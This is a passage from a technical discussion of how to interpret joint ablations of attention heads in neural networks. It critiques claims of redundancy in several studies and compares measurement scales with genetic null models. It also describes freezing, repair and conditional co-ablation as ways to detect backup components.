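| Capped sum or backup | Costs little | Costs a lot | Positive | Negative |
| Chain | Costs a lot | Costs little more | Negative | Positive |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues use opposite sign conventions for two interactions in the same paper, so the meaning of a sign depends on the formula. They define the interaction between one head and the rest of the model as the noising effect minus the denoising effect, which makes it negative for heads whose work others can do. The interaction between two ablated heads follows the damage formula, so it is positive for such heads.

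#### The jet-tagger study

Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a small transformer that classifies jets, which are sprays of particles from collisions, by whether they came from a top quark. The model has 16 attention heads in its four main layers. Rai and Ganguly selected six that together preserve most of its performance and zero-ablated each of the 15 possible pairs. They measured the drop in a margin, the log-probability of "top quark" minus that of the alternative.

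They published, for each pair, the joint damage and the sum of the two single damages. Solving those sums gives the single damages in the table below. L0H1 is head 1 in layer 0, the first layer.

| Heads | Single damages | Sum | Joint damage | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1 and L0H2 | 1.51 and 0.73 | 2.24 | 0.73 | −1.51 |
| L1H3 and L1H0 | 1.50 and 0.74 | 2.24 | 0.74 | −1.50 |
| L1H3 and L1H1 | 1.50 and 0.64 | 2.14 | 0.64 | −1.50 |
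| L1H0 and L1H1 | 0.74 and 0.64 | 1.38 | 0.64 | −0.74 |
| L0H1 and L1H3 | 1.51 and 1.50 | 3.01 | 2.57 | −0.44 |
| L0H2 and L1H3 | 0.73 and 1.50 | 2.23 | 2.25 | +0.02 |
| L1H1 and L3H3 | 0.64 and 0.54 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.00 |

Rai and Ganguly call the pairs with the most negative interactions strongly redundant and suggest that when one head is missing, the other partially compensates. The damage from removing heads one at a time contradicts this. Removing L0H1 alone does 1.51 logits of damage, more than removing any of the other five heads, so L0H2 can't be making up for its loss. L0H2 also can't respond to the removal of L0H1, because the two are in the same layer. Rai and Ganguly also cite as support that the two heads write very similar vectors on average, but two heads can write similar vectors and both be necessary.

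A simple chain doesn't fit the same-layer pairs either. Removing both ends of a chain should do about as much damage as removing the more important one, but here it does only as much as removing the less important one. If we take this result literally, removing L0H2 in addition to L0H1 would repair half of the damage, so L0H2 would have to be harmful whenever L0H1 is absent.

Such reversals are possible. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues divided the heads of GPT-2 small into the indirect object circuit and all the rest, the rest added 1.44 logits to the margin while the circuit was intact and subtracted 1.08 once it was removed. However, the joint damage matches the weaker head's damage to within rounding in all four same-layer pairs and in none of the 11 pairs from different layers. If reversals caused this, it would be a remarkable coincidence. A fault in the joint ablation would explain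 it more simply. If switching off the second head in a layer switched the first one back on, the joint run would ablate only one head.

Among the other pairs, every one that combines L0H1 with a head in a later layer has an interaction between −0.31 and −0.44. Rai and Ganguly found in a separate test that L0H1 strongly influences these heads, which fits a partial chain. Most of the remaining pairs are close to additive.

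#### The sycophancy study

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, applied the same labels to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with people at the expense of accuracy. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-it, a Google language model, to play characters who agree for different reasons, then ablated attention heads. The pairs in this table come from the character who agrees in order to keep relationships warm. The damage is the KL divergence from the model's original predictions.

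| Heads | Sum of single damages | Joint damage | Joint damage divided by sum | Label in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L22H9 and L22H3 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 1.74 | Synergistic |
| L26H6 and L22H9 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 1.51 | Synergistic |
| L26H6 and L22H3 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 1.43 | Synergistic |
| L22H10 and L22H11 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.24 | Strongly redundant |
| L22H9 and L18H5 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.28 | Strongly redundant |
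| L22H3 and L18H5 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.16 | Strongly redundant |

In the last three pairs, the joint damage is small compared with the single damages. Based on the sums, removing L22H9 alone causes damage of about 0.010 and removing L18H5 alone about 0.007, while removing both causes only 0.004. Jain and colleagues describe the heads in these pairs as backups that can substitute for each other, but if they were, the single damages would be small compared with the joint damage.

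Two heads that push a logit in opposite directions would produce this pattern without interacting. Suppose one head raises the logit by 0.2 and another lowers it by 0.2. Removing either one shifts the prediction, but removing both leaves it unchanged. If damage is measured as the drop in the logit, the single ablations give +0.2 and −0.2, which add up to the joint result of 0. KL divergence is never negative, so both single ablations count as positive damage, while the joint ablation counts as none.

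The same measure can also make independent voters look synergistic. For small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift in the logits. Removing two heads that shift the logits equally in the same direction therefore causes about four times the damage of removing one, or twice the sum of their single damages. Two heads whose logit shifts add can have any ratio between 0 and 2, depending on how well their directions agree. All six ratios in the table fall within this range, so they are consistent with no interaction.

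Jain and colleagues also removed their six highest-priority heads together. The joint damage was 0.006, while the damages from removing each head alone summed to 0.032. Mutual compensation would have pushed the joint damage above the sum, because the other five heads would have reduced the damage in each single ablation. When all six were ablated, none could compensate for the others, because an ablated head contributes nothing to the output. The result therefore doesn't support their conclusion that the heads compensate for each other almost entirely when all of them are ablated.

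#### Overlap and redundancy in other studies

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports ablations of five induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence, and of a larger group of heads that contains them. In four models, the separate effects of removing the five heads and removing the rest of the group add up to far more than the effect of removing the whole group at once. The paper describes this subadditive damage as overlap, which is a more fitting word because the sum counts some of the loss twice.

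Even when a paper uses "redundancy" in its ordinary sense, its explanation may be wrong. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tests models that process both images and text on pictures that conflict with what the models have learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, the experimenters jointly ablated 21 heads that promote the answer from prior knowledge. In 85.5% of the examples where this changed the model's answer, ablating any one of the heads alone did not, and the paper calls this redundancy. But individual ablations lowered the margin of the prior answer by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. Components that add their votes could produce the same result, as with Ye's sorting models.

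## On which scale should the effects add?

Whether two effects add up depends on the scale used to measure them. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) give an everyday example in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*. On a 100-kilometre trip, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14, even though both are gains of 10 km/h. Similarly, the same ablation runs can be measured by the margin, the probability of the right answer or the share of right answers, and damages that add on one of these scales usually don't add on the others.

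### The same votes in logits and in probabilities

Suppose three voters each add 1 logit and the rest of the network adds nothing, so the intact margin is 3. If only two answers compete, the margin determines the probability of the right one:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin))

| Voters removed | Margin | Damage in logits | Probability | Damage in probability | Sum of single damages in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
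| None | 3 | 0 | 0.953 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 2 | 1 | 0.881 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Two | 1 | 2 | 0.731 | 0.222 | 0.144 |
| Three | 0 | 3 | 0.500 | 0.453 | 0.215 |

The damages add exactly in logits but not in probability. Removing two voters together lowers the probability by 0.222, while removing each one separately lowers it by a total of only 0.144. The curve that converts margins to probabilities is nearly flat close to 1 and steepest at 0.5, so as the probability falls toward 0.5, each lost logit lowers it more than the one before. An experimenter who looked only at the probabilities would find superadditive damage and might mistake it for compensation.

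The curve flattens again at its lower end, and the error reverses. In the next table, two components each add 2 logits to the margin, and the sentences differ only in their margin before ablation.

| Intact margin | Probability intact | One removed | Both removed | Sum of single damages | Joint damage | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.202 | 0.482 | +0.280 |
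| 2 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.018 | 0.762 | 0.482 | −0.280 |

The same two voters appear to back each other up on the first sentence, act independently on the second and form a chain on the third. In the last row, adding the single damages would predict a probability of −0.262. Probabilities can't be negative, so the joint damage has to be smaller than the sum. The interaction averages zero over the three sentences only because the errors cancel.

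Probabilities can also hide a real interaction. If the probability is 0.5 in the intact network, 0.3 after either single ablation and 0.1 after both, the damages in probability add exactly. The corresponding margins are 0, −0.85, −0.85 and −2.20, so the joint damage in logits exceeds the sum of the single damages by 0.50.

### Counting flipped answers

Accuracy and flip rates discard even more information, because an answer counts as right until its margin crosses zero. Suppose the three voters, each worth 1 logit, are opposed by a push of 0.5 logits towards the wrong answer. The margin is 2.5 in the intact network and falls to 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5 as the voters are removed one by one. Only the third removal changes the answer, so in a flip count, three voters whose effects simply add look like a system that tolerates damage up to a threshold and then collapses.

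Over many sentences, the flip rate depends on how the intact margins are spread. If 100 sentences have margins spread evenly between 0 and 4, removing one, two or three of these voters flips 25, 50 or 75 answers, so the effects add. If all 100 margins lie between 2 and 3, the same removals flip 0, 0 and 100. The voters behave the same way in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of sentences.

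An early study of paired ablations relied on such counts. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and removed pairs of units from its 20-unit first hidden layer. Removing some pairs did more damage than the two single removals combined. For one pair, the network misread more than half of the sixes only when both units were gone. They concluded that the units represented the same features redundantly.

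Units in the same layer can't respond to each other's removal, so neither unit in a pair was compensating for the other. If the network can still classify some digits correctly after losing one vote but not after losing two, that would explain the result without any special overlap between the units. The same reasoning explains why some joint removals improved accuracy by more than the sum of the separate effects, since two small shifts toward the right answer can together correct a digit that neither corrects alone. For example, removing units 5 and 10 together raised accuracy on fives by 5.16 percentage points, while removing them separately raised it by 3.14 and 0.45.

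### The sorting models

The same problem affects Ye's evidence that components in the sorting models compensate for one another. The single ablations lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average and the joint ablation lowered it by 43.8, which Ye describes as 14 times the damage expected from the individual results.

The factor of 14 compares the joint damage with the average damage from one component, but the additive prediction is the sum over all components. Ye counted 35 attention heads in this group across the ten trained models, or about 3.5 per model. Their single damages would sum to roughly 11 points per model, which makes the joint damage about four times the sum. This excess is still large, but it varies a lot between models. In one model, the single ablations reduced accuracy by 9 points on average and the joint ablation reduced it by 14. The group has at least two components,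 so the single damages must sum to at least 18 points, and the joint damage is subadditive. In two other models, the joint ablation reduced accuracy to zero.

Exact-match accuracy can't show what caused the excess, because a list counts as correct as long as every item has a positive margin. Suppose a model sorts 70 of 100 lists correctly, and four voters each add 1 logit to every item's margin. The smallest margin is below 1 logit in 3 of the correct lists, between 1 and 4 in 41, and above 4 in 26. Removing one voter then lowers accuracy by 3 points and removing all four lowers it by 44, which is close to Ye's averages, even though the votes add exactly.

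This example assumes that the model got few of the correct lists right by a small margin, which may seem unlikely when it already gets 30 lists wrong. But accuracy shows only the net change, so an ablation that makes ten correct lists wrong and seven wrong lists right lowers it by just 3 points. Some single ablations must have corrected some lists, because single ablations raised accuracy on average in two of Ye's models. We would need the margins on individual items to tell how much harm each removal did.

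Ye's selection also favours components that do little damage when ablated alone. Ye ranked the 20 components of each model by a gradient-based score and by the damage from ablating each one, then selected those whose gradient rank was at least six places higher than their damage rank.

The heads' positions also make mutual compensation less likely. Of the 35 heads, 21 are in the second of the four layers, and heads in the same layer can't respond to each other. Later components might still have compensated for them, but this would be a different mechanism from the one Ye proposes. Ye presents the account of redundant circuits as a hypothesis, and says that confirming it would require measuring how the circuits form during training.

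### The strawberry question

Flip counts cause the same difficulty in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*. Its pictures showed objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and the question was what colour the object usually is. Qwen-VL 7B originally got 212 answers right, and ablating 21 heads together flipped 145 of them. For 124 of those 145, the 85.5% from the previous section, ablating any single head did not flip the answer. The most influential head flipped only 9.4% of the 212 answers by itself.

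The study calls such examples "fully compensated", but they could also occur if the effects add. Removing a single head lowers the margin by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, so removing all 21 would lower it by at least 4.2 if the losses add. An answer with a margin of 3 in the intact network would then survive any single ablation but flip under the joint one. The study reports the joint ablation in flips rather than logits, so it doesn't show whether the joint loss was larger than, equal to or smaller than the sum.

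The result was very different in another model, PaliGemma 3B. Only 35.3% of the answers that flipped under joint ablation survived when each head was ablated alone, and ablating just one of the eight heads flipped 58.7% of all answers. The study concludes that the amount of redundancy depends on the architecture. The figures show that influence is more concentrated in PaliGemma, but a network with one large vote and several small ones would produce such figures without any redundancy.

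### Null models in genetics

Geneticists face the same choice of scale when they disable two genes in one organism. They usually measure fitness, often as the growth rate relative to that of an unmutated strain, whose fitness is 1. They then compare the double mutant's fitness with the prediction of a null model, a formula that assumes the two mutations don't interact. *Defining genetic interaction* (Mani, St.Onge and colleagues, 2008) compares four such formulas. The table applies three of them to a hypothetical case in which two mutations lower fitness to 0.8 and 0.7 separately, and to 0.56 together.

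| Null model | Formula | Predicted fitness | Conclusion from a measured 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | x + y − 1 | 0.50 | Less harmful together than expected |
| Multiplicative | x · y | 0.56 | No interaction |
| Minimum | the smaller of x and y | 0.70 | More harmful together than expected |

The fourth formula, a logarithmic one, predicts 0.55 here and is nearly equivalent to the multiplicative model for all harmful mutations.

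A multiplicative model on one scale is additive on another. *The strength of genetic interactions scales weakly with mutational effects* points out that multiplying growth rates is the same as adding their logarithms. The minimum model assumes instead that the slowest process limits growth, so milder damage elsewhere makes no difference. Under this model, the chain from the previous section would count as having no interaction, because the joint damage equals the larger single damage.

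The choice of scale can strongly affect which pairs count as interacting. When Mani and colleagues used separate growth measurements to re-examine 63 weak interactions from an earlier yeast study, they confirmed 53 under the minimum model and 21 under the multiplicative one. The formulas agreed when both mutations were mild, because even a curved scale is nearly straight over a short range, but they diverged for severe mutations. For 35 pairs, the additive model predicted negative growth, much as adding damages predicted a negative probability above. All 35 double mutants grew, so the additive model classified all 35 pairs as interacting.

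Geneticists usually choose between the models by assuming that two randomly chosen genes rarely interact, so a good null model should leave most pairs without an interaction. *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models* (Fuentes Valenzuela, Francois and Skotheim, 2025) found strong support for the multiplicative model by this standard, using growth data from a collection of over 20 million yeast strains. For pairs in which the healthier single mutant had a fitness of 72%, the multiplicative model's median error was 0.8%, while the additive model's predictions were typically 9.8% too low and the minimum model's 16.8% too high.

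No single formula for combining two effects is best in every case. Calzone, Barillot and Zinovyev (2015), in *Predicting genetic interactions from Boolean models of biological networks*, simulated mutations in three models of cell signalling and chose the formula whose predictions correlated best with the results for the double mutants. The best formula could change with the model, the outcome and even the starting conditions.

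The geneticists' standard, choosing the scale on which most interactions disappear, is harder to justify for neural networks. Researchers usually pick heads for joint ablation because they seem to do the same job, so they can't assume that most pairs are independent. If they used this standard, they would be assuming the additive voting they are testing for.

*EFN-4/Ephrin converges with SAX-3/Robo, UNC-6/Netrin, and Heparan Sulfate Proteoglycan signaling*, a study of cell migration in worms, uses a null model specific to counts of affected organisms. It predicts that two mutations together will affect a proportion p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the proportions affected by each mutation alone. This formula doesn't suit flipped answers, because it assumes that each ablation flips an independent selection of them. With additive votes, the answers with the smallest margins flip first, whichever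 voter is missing. In the earlier example with evenly spread margins, removing either of two voters flips 25% of the answers and removing both flips 50%, while the formula predicts 44%.

### Fitting one response curve

If the right scale is unknown, researchers can estimate it from the data. Sailer and Harms (2017) do this for mutations in *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps* ("epistasis" is the geneticists' word for interaction). They measure many combinations of mutations and estimate each mutation's average effect. For every combination, they add the average effects of its mutations and plot the measured outcome against the total. They then fit one smooth, steadily rising curve through all the points, use it to convert the measurements to a scale on which effects add, and look for interactions in whatever the added effects don't explain.

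The method can distinguish a curved scale from an interaction between particular mutations. If only the scale is curved, the outcome depends only on the additive total, so all the points lie on one curve. A specific interaction moves the combinations that contain those mutations off the curve. Similarly, if removing heads A and B has the same additive total as removing C and D, a curved scale alone should make both joint ablations do the same damage. If removing A and B does much more damage, no single curve can explain both results.

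To show what happens without this step, Sailer and Harms simulated five mutations with purely additive effects and passed the total through a gently saturating curve. A standard analysis then found nonexistent interactions among as many as four mutations. In another simulation, which included real interactions, their estimates explained 93% of the variance in the true values when they first fitted the curve, but only 24% when they ignored it.

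They also reanalysed seven sets of real measurements and found curved scales in five. In one set, on antibiotic resistance, two large pair interactions almost vanished after the correction, and six of 27 interaction terms changed sign. But interactions among three or more mutations remained in all seven sets and accounted for 12.7% of the variation on average, so correcting the scale doesn't necessarily remove every interaction.

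A very flexible curve could fit almost anything, including the interactions the researcher is looking for, so Sailer and Harms recommend the simplest curve that describes the data well. *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* (2024) raises the more basic objection that a curve and a set of specific interactions can each stand in for the other mathematically, so a good fit doesn't show which is closer to the mechanism. Newer software such as *MoCHI* (2024) estimates the curve and the pair interactions together, in one case from 3,072 variants of a short stretch of a human gene.

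The method needs many combinations of ablations, and an ordinary pair test has only four runs. The 1,024 combinations of ten heads that Aghilar and colleagues ran on GPT-2 small would be enough to attempt it. But a single curve can only correct for a nonlinearity that acts on the total. If a unit inside the network saturates on the combined output of A and B alone, their joint effect will still depart from the curve, just as it would if B were a backup for A.

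### Interactions that no rescaling removes

Some interactions remain on every scale. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, identified which ones do in memory experiments, where psychologists measure the probability of recall but want to know how much information a person has retained. Loftus assumed only that recall always improves with more information, which makes the curve connecting them strictly monotone. An interaction is removable if some strictly monotone rescaling makes it disappear.

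Most interactions between two components are removable by rescaling the margin. In the example that opened the previous section, removing B lowers the margin from 3 to 2.5 when A is present and from 2 to 0.9 when A is absent. A rescaling that stretches the upper interval and compresses the lower one can make the two drops equal, which reduces the interaction to zero. This works whenever removing either component lowers the margin both with and without the other.

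It fails in two situations:

- A component's effect changes sign. A strictly monotone rescaling preserves the order of the results, so it can't turn an improvement into damage. As *From genotypes to organisms* (2020) explains for mutations, such a curve can account for effects that change in size but not for effects that change direction. At least one head in the indirect object circuit shows such a reversal.
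- A component's effect goes from exactly zero to something. Equal results stay equal after a strictly monotone rescaling, and unequal ones stay unequal. If removing B changes nothing while A is present and lowers the margin by 2 once A is gone, the interaction remains on every such scale.

The threshold backup meets the second condition, but so does the capped sum, which contains only voters. Its cap is flat above 2, so it isn't strictly monotone. A non-removable interaction therefore rules out a strictly monotone distortion of an additive total, but not saturation inside the network.

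Accuracy can also stay exactly the same while the margin falls, so researchers should look for zero effects in the margin itself. Even there, noise makes an exact zero impossible to confirm. If B's effect grows from 0.01 logits to 1 when A is missing, rescaling the margin can technically remove the interaction, but only with a curve about a hundred times steeper in one place than in the other. Researchers can check whether such a curve is plausible by removing other components, because the curve should distort their effects in the same way.

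Loftus notes that a curve that only flattens towards the top allows more conclusions than an arbitrary monotone curve, whereas an S-shaped curve does not, because it bends both ways. The probability curve is S-shaped overall, but it only flattens above 0.5. If all four probabilities are above 0.5 and each removal lowers them, superadditive damage in probability could come from components whose effects simply add in logits. Additive or subadditive damage in probability implies subadditive damage in logits, which such components would not produce.

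### Why logits are the better default

Experimenters don't have to estimate the curve for the last step of a language model, because they know the formula that converts logits into probabilities and can undo it exactly. The margin equals the logarithm of the right answer's probability minus the logarithm of the competing answer's probability, however many other tokens are possible. The logarithm of the right answer's probability alone doesn't have this advantage, because it also depends on the logits of all the other tokens.

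Experimenters should convert probabilities to margins for each sentence before averaging. Sentences with different intact margins lie on different parts of the curve relating margin to probability, and their positions can't be recovered from an average probability. Margins can be averaged because if the damages to the margin add on every sentence, their averages add too.

Because the margin sums the components' outputs, it is reasonable to expect the effects of ablating voters that write directly to the output to add. They may not, because later components may process the votes nonlinearly, as in the capped sum, and the final normalisation can change the value of every vote. Suppose two voters and the rest of the network each contribute 2 before normalisation, and the divisor σ falls from 2.0 to 1.8 when one voter is removed and to 1.6 when both are. The margins are then 6/2.0 = 3.00, 4/1.8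 = 2.22 and 2/1.6 = 1.25. Each single ablation lowers the margin by 0.78, and the joint ablation lowers it by 1.75, which is 0.19 more than the sum of the two single effects, even though the remaining components' outputs have not changed.

Probabilities and accuracy are still the right measures for some purposes, such as when an engineer needs to know how often a damaged model will fail. Researchers who want to find out how the components combine also need the margins. They should publish the underlying measurements, as Mani and colleagues advised geneticists to do, so that others can recalculate the interactions on another scale.

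## How can one tell whether a surviving component responded?

The capped sum and the threshold backup showed that a positive interaction doesn't reveal whether B responded to the removal of A. The experimenter therefore has to measure B itself.

### Comparing B's output before and after

The simplest check is to record B's output in the intact network and again after ablating A. B's output changes in the threshold backup but not in the capped sum.

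The output of a real attention head is a vector of many numbers, and removing something upstream usually changes some of them slightly. Only changes that affect the margin matter, so experimenters often compare B's direct contribution to the margin in the two runs, as McGrath and colleagues did for whole layers. Gupta and colleagues use σ from the intact run for both runs, because otherwise a change in normalisation would look like a change in B.

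Gong and colleagues found that, on the indirect object task, backup head 10.6 contributed 0.07 logits in the intact GPT-2 small and 0.21 after they removed the three name movers, while a randomly chosen head stayed near zero. Rescaling alone can't explain this increase, since σ would have to shrink to a third of its value. They also measured the length of the output vectors, which grew by 15% on average for the eight backups and by 0.6% for random heads. Length is weaker evidence, because a longer vector doesn't necessarily increase the margin.

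Direct contributions leave out B's effects through later components. If B's new output causes a later head to promote the right name, this comparison attributes that effect to the later head.

### Freezing B

Freezing captures the indirect consequences too. The experimenter saves B's output from the intact network, then ablates A and overwrites B's output with the saved one. Everything after B runs as usual. Gong and colleagues define repair as the margin that this costs:

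repair by B = margin with A ablated − margin with A ablated and B frozen

The table applies the formula to the small networks used earlier to illustrate interactions. The rest of each network again adds a constant 1.

| Network | B's intact output | Margin with A ablated | A ablated, B frozen | Repair by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Capped sum | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Threshold backup | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
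| Proportional compensator | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Partial eraser | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Partial chain | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Freezing B distinguishes the two networks, which ablation could not do. In the threshold backup, the margin falls from 3 to 1 because B can no longer switch on. In the capped sum, the margin stays at 3 because B writes 2 whether or not it is frozen.

Repair is the same for the proportional compensator and the partial eraser, so freezing B doesn't show whether B replaced A's output or merely stopped cancelling it. B's output in the intact network distinguishes the two cases, since an eraser's output is negative. In the partial chain, repair is negative because B writes less when A is removed, and freezing B preserves a contribution that would otherwise disappear.

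Freezing B removes only the change in its contribution when the other component is ablated, whereas a joint ablation also removes what B contributed in the intact network. With zero ablation, the two interventions are equivalent if B is a backup that writes nothing in the intact network.

Path patching, an older method, uses the same operation. Wang and colleagues changed one head's output and froze all the other heads, so the change could not have an effect through them. Freezing B alone shows how much B's response contributes to the gap between the direct and total effects.

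In each of six Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues ablated enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. On one set of prompts, they identified the smallest group of surviving heads that accounted for 90% of the increases in contribution. They then froze these backup heads on 2,000 new prompts, so that heads that had only seemed to respond by chance would not inflate the result. Freezing them increased the damage in every model, by 0.10 to 0.84 logits.

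The largest increase occurred in the model with 2.8 billion parameters. There, the surviving heads outside the name-suppressing group raised their direct contributions by only 0.09 logits overall, but freezing 19 of them caused a drop of 0.84 logits. A researcher who compared only direct contributions would have concluded that the heads hardly mattered.

In the converse test, *replay*, the experimenter inserts B's output from the run without A into the intact network. In the threshold backup, this raises the margin from 3 to 5, which shows that B's response can move the margin by itself. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) combines replay with freezing to study how changes in earlier attention layers reach the heads that choose between answer options. It applies both tests to the heads' attention patterns, which determine the tokens they read from, and lets the information they copy change. In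 both tests, the patterns carried a substantial part of the effect.

### Is B downstream of A?

B can respond only if it comes after A in the network. Freezing a component upstream of A replaces its output with an identical one, so any change in the margin means the code has a bug. Backup heads 9.0 and 9.7 cannot respond to the name movers, so they contributed nothing to the 0.57 logits lost when Gong and colleagues froze all eight backups.

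In the same circuit, Ahmad and colleagues altered the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 by varying amounts and measured how the effects of the other heads changed. Twelve of those heads served as controls because they are not downstream of the name movers, so their outputs stayed the same. The measured effects of six of them still shifted slightly, because later components processed the same outputs differently. The typical shift was about a tenth of that for downstream heads. In a statistical test, the researchers found no reliable change in any of the twelve, but they did find one in head 8.10 when they left out the measurements from the intact model. Small changes in a head's effect are therefore poor evidence that the head itself responded.

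A component downstream of an ablation can respond to it, but its position doesn't show what triggers the response. Gupta and colleagues removed the name-retrieving heads' output only from the input to selected later heads, while every other component still received it. The backup heads, which contribute more after a full ablation, now contributed about the same as before or slightly less, so in the full ablation they were apparently responding to wider changes in the network. Heads that suppress the predicted name suppressed it less after this selective cut, so they seem to depend directly on the missing signal.

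### Searching for candidates with conditional co-ablation

These tests need a candidate, and a model can have hundreds or thousands of heads. Gong and colleagues propose conditional co-ablation, which ranks every component by how much more it matters once a known primary set is gone. For a primary set S and a candidate u, the procedure is:

1. Ablate u in the intact network and record how the logits change.
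2. Ablate all of S together and record the resulting logits as a new baseline.
3. Ablate u in addition to S and record how the logits change from that baseline.
4. Convert both changes to a single size each, and subtract the size from step 1 from the size in step 3.

The size covers the whole vocabulary, so the method doesn't require a right answer:

size = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

Here vᵢ is the change in the logit of token i, pᵢ is that token's probability in the intact model, and v̄ is the average change weighted by these probabilities. Subtracting v̄ removes any shift common to all logits, since such a shift would leave the probabilities unchanged.

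Gong and colleagues' result that the growth in u's effect equals the sum of its interactions with S follows from a cancellation. Two primaries, A and B, and a candidate C are enough to show it. On the margin, the growth in C's effect is

D(ABC) − D(AB) − D(C)

D(ABC) is the sum of the three single damages, the three pair interactions and the three-way interaction. Subtracting D(AB) removes D(A), D(B) and I(A,B). Also subtracting D(C) leaves I(A,C) + I(B,C) + I(A,B,C). With a larger set, every term that doesn't involve the candidate cancels in the same way.

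Scoring all candidates takes two runs per candidate plus two shared runs, or 284 runs over the prompts for the 141 heads of GPT-2 small that are not name movers. Calculating each interaction separately would require testing every subset of S with and without the candidate. That is 16 combinations per candidate for three primaries and more than two million for 20. Gong and colleagues scored GPT-2 small in about six seconds and the 1,024 heads of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in six minutes. But speed alone is no reason to prefer growth to repair, because freezing each of the 141 heads in turn would take only 143 runs.

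The theorem holds exactly for the change in the logits, but the score compares the squared sizes of effects. An effect that grows from 0 to 1 scores 1, while one that grows from 2 to 3 scores 5, so the same increase scores higher for a component that already mattered. The score can also miss a component whose effect changes direction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating backup head 11.2 raises the margin by 0.36 logits in the intact model but lowers it by 0.24 once the name movers are removed. The interaction is +0.60, but the size of the effect shrinks, so a squared score calculated on the margin would be negative.

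### How well the score finds known backups

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the eight backup name movers. They again measured how often a backup ranked above another head, a score called the area under the curve.

| Ranking of heads | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Best gradient-based score in the intact network | 0.665 |
| Size of the effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth, counting only pair interactions | 0.927 |
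| Growth, counting all interactions | 0.941 |
| Growth after removing matched sets instead | about 0.40 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing each head's effect before and after the removal. Heads that were important all along also score high when effects are measured only after the removal, and subtracting their intact effects lowers them in the ranking. Gong and colleagues reached 0.938 when they took the same difference with a gradient-based score, so the method doesn't depend much on how they measured each effect. Dividing the size of the effect after removal by the size of the intact effect gave 0.984, but this ratio becomes unstable when the intact effect is close to zero.

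To test whether any comparable disturbance would expose the same heads, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for the 16 that most resembled the name movers in the damage they caused, how far they shifted the logits, and their depth in the network. On new prompts, removing these matched sets ranked the backups worse than chance on average, while removing the name movers still scored about 0.94. The backups' growth is therefore specific to the name movers.

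However, this control matches the groups by the damage that remains after any repair. Removing the name movers takes away about 2.5 logits of direct contribution but lowers the margin by only 0.28. Removing a random group that lowers the margin by the same amount probably takes away much less direct contribution, so the control doesn't compare losses that were equal before repair.

The choice of primary set also matters in other ways. One name mover alone gave an area of 0.94, but adding four heads from outside the circuit to all three name movers lowered the area to 0.74. Leaving name movers out of the primary set apparently does less harm than including heads from outside the circuit.

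A ranking can also have a high area under the curve despite many errors at the top, since only eight of the 141 candidates are backups. Four of the eight highest-ranked heads were backups. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the list of backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who replaced outputs with those from another sentence, found that ablating the name movers barely changed the effects of heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10.

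### Growth without a response

Conditional co-ablation detects components that matter more after another component is removed, whether or not they respond to the removal. In the capped sum, B's effect grows from 0 to 2 when A is missing, although B's output never changes. The score would therefore rank B the same as the threshold backup.

Gong and colleagues used a network with the same property to prove that intact measurements can miss a backup. The backup's effect grows from 0 to 1, but its activation never changes, so freezing it makes no difference and repair is zero. Repair would be 1 if the experimenter counted the factor that lets the backup through as part of the backup.

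In trained models, growth and repair are only weakly correlated. Gong and colleagues compared them in 12 further cases, using three sentence or sequence formats with each of four primary sets, and measured them on separate prompts. The rank correlation across heads was positive in 11 cases but averaged only 0.123. It was about 0.20 for the name movers, 0.19 for induction heads, 0.07 for S-inhibition heads and 0.03 for heads that detect duplicate tokens. Most heads probably repair almost nothing, and noise in their order could lower the correlation even if the two measures agreed on the few important heads. A high growth score is still a reason to test a head by freezing it, but it can't replace that test.

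### What freezing can get wrong

Freezing puts an output from the intact network into the ablated one, where it may not fit. Rai and Ganguly saw a related problem in their jet classifier when they copied the output of one head at a time from a normal run into a corrupted one. For four of the six heads, this made performance worse, which they attribute to a mismatch with the rest of the corrupted run. An ablation usually disturbs less of the network than a corrupted input does, but freezing could still cause a smaller mismatch.

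The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model may be an example. Gupta and colleagues removed 0.89 logits of direct contribution. When they also froze the backups and the heads that suppress the predicted name, the damage reached 1.77. Freezing every surviving component and σ would have produced damage of exactly 0.89, so the other 0.88 must have come from the parts left unfrozen. Those parts were reacting to a combination that the network doesn't produce by itself, in which the ablated heads are missing but the backups give the same output as when those heads are present. Under the repair formula, any such extra harm counts as repair by the frozen heads.

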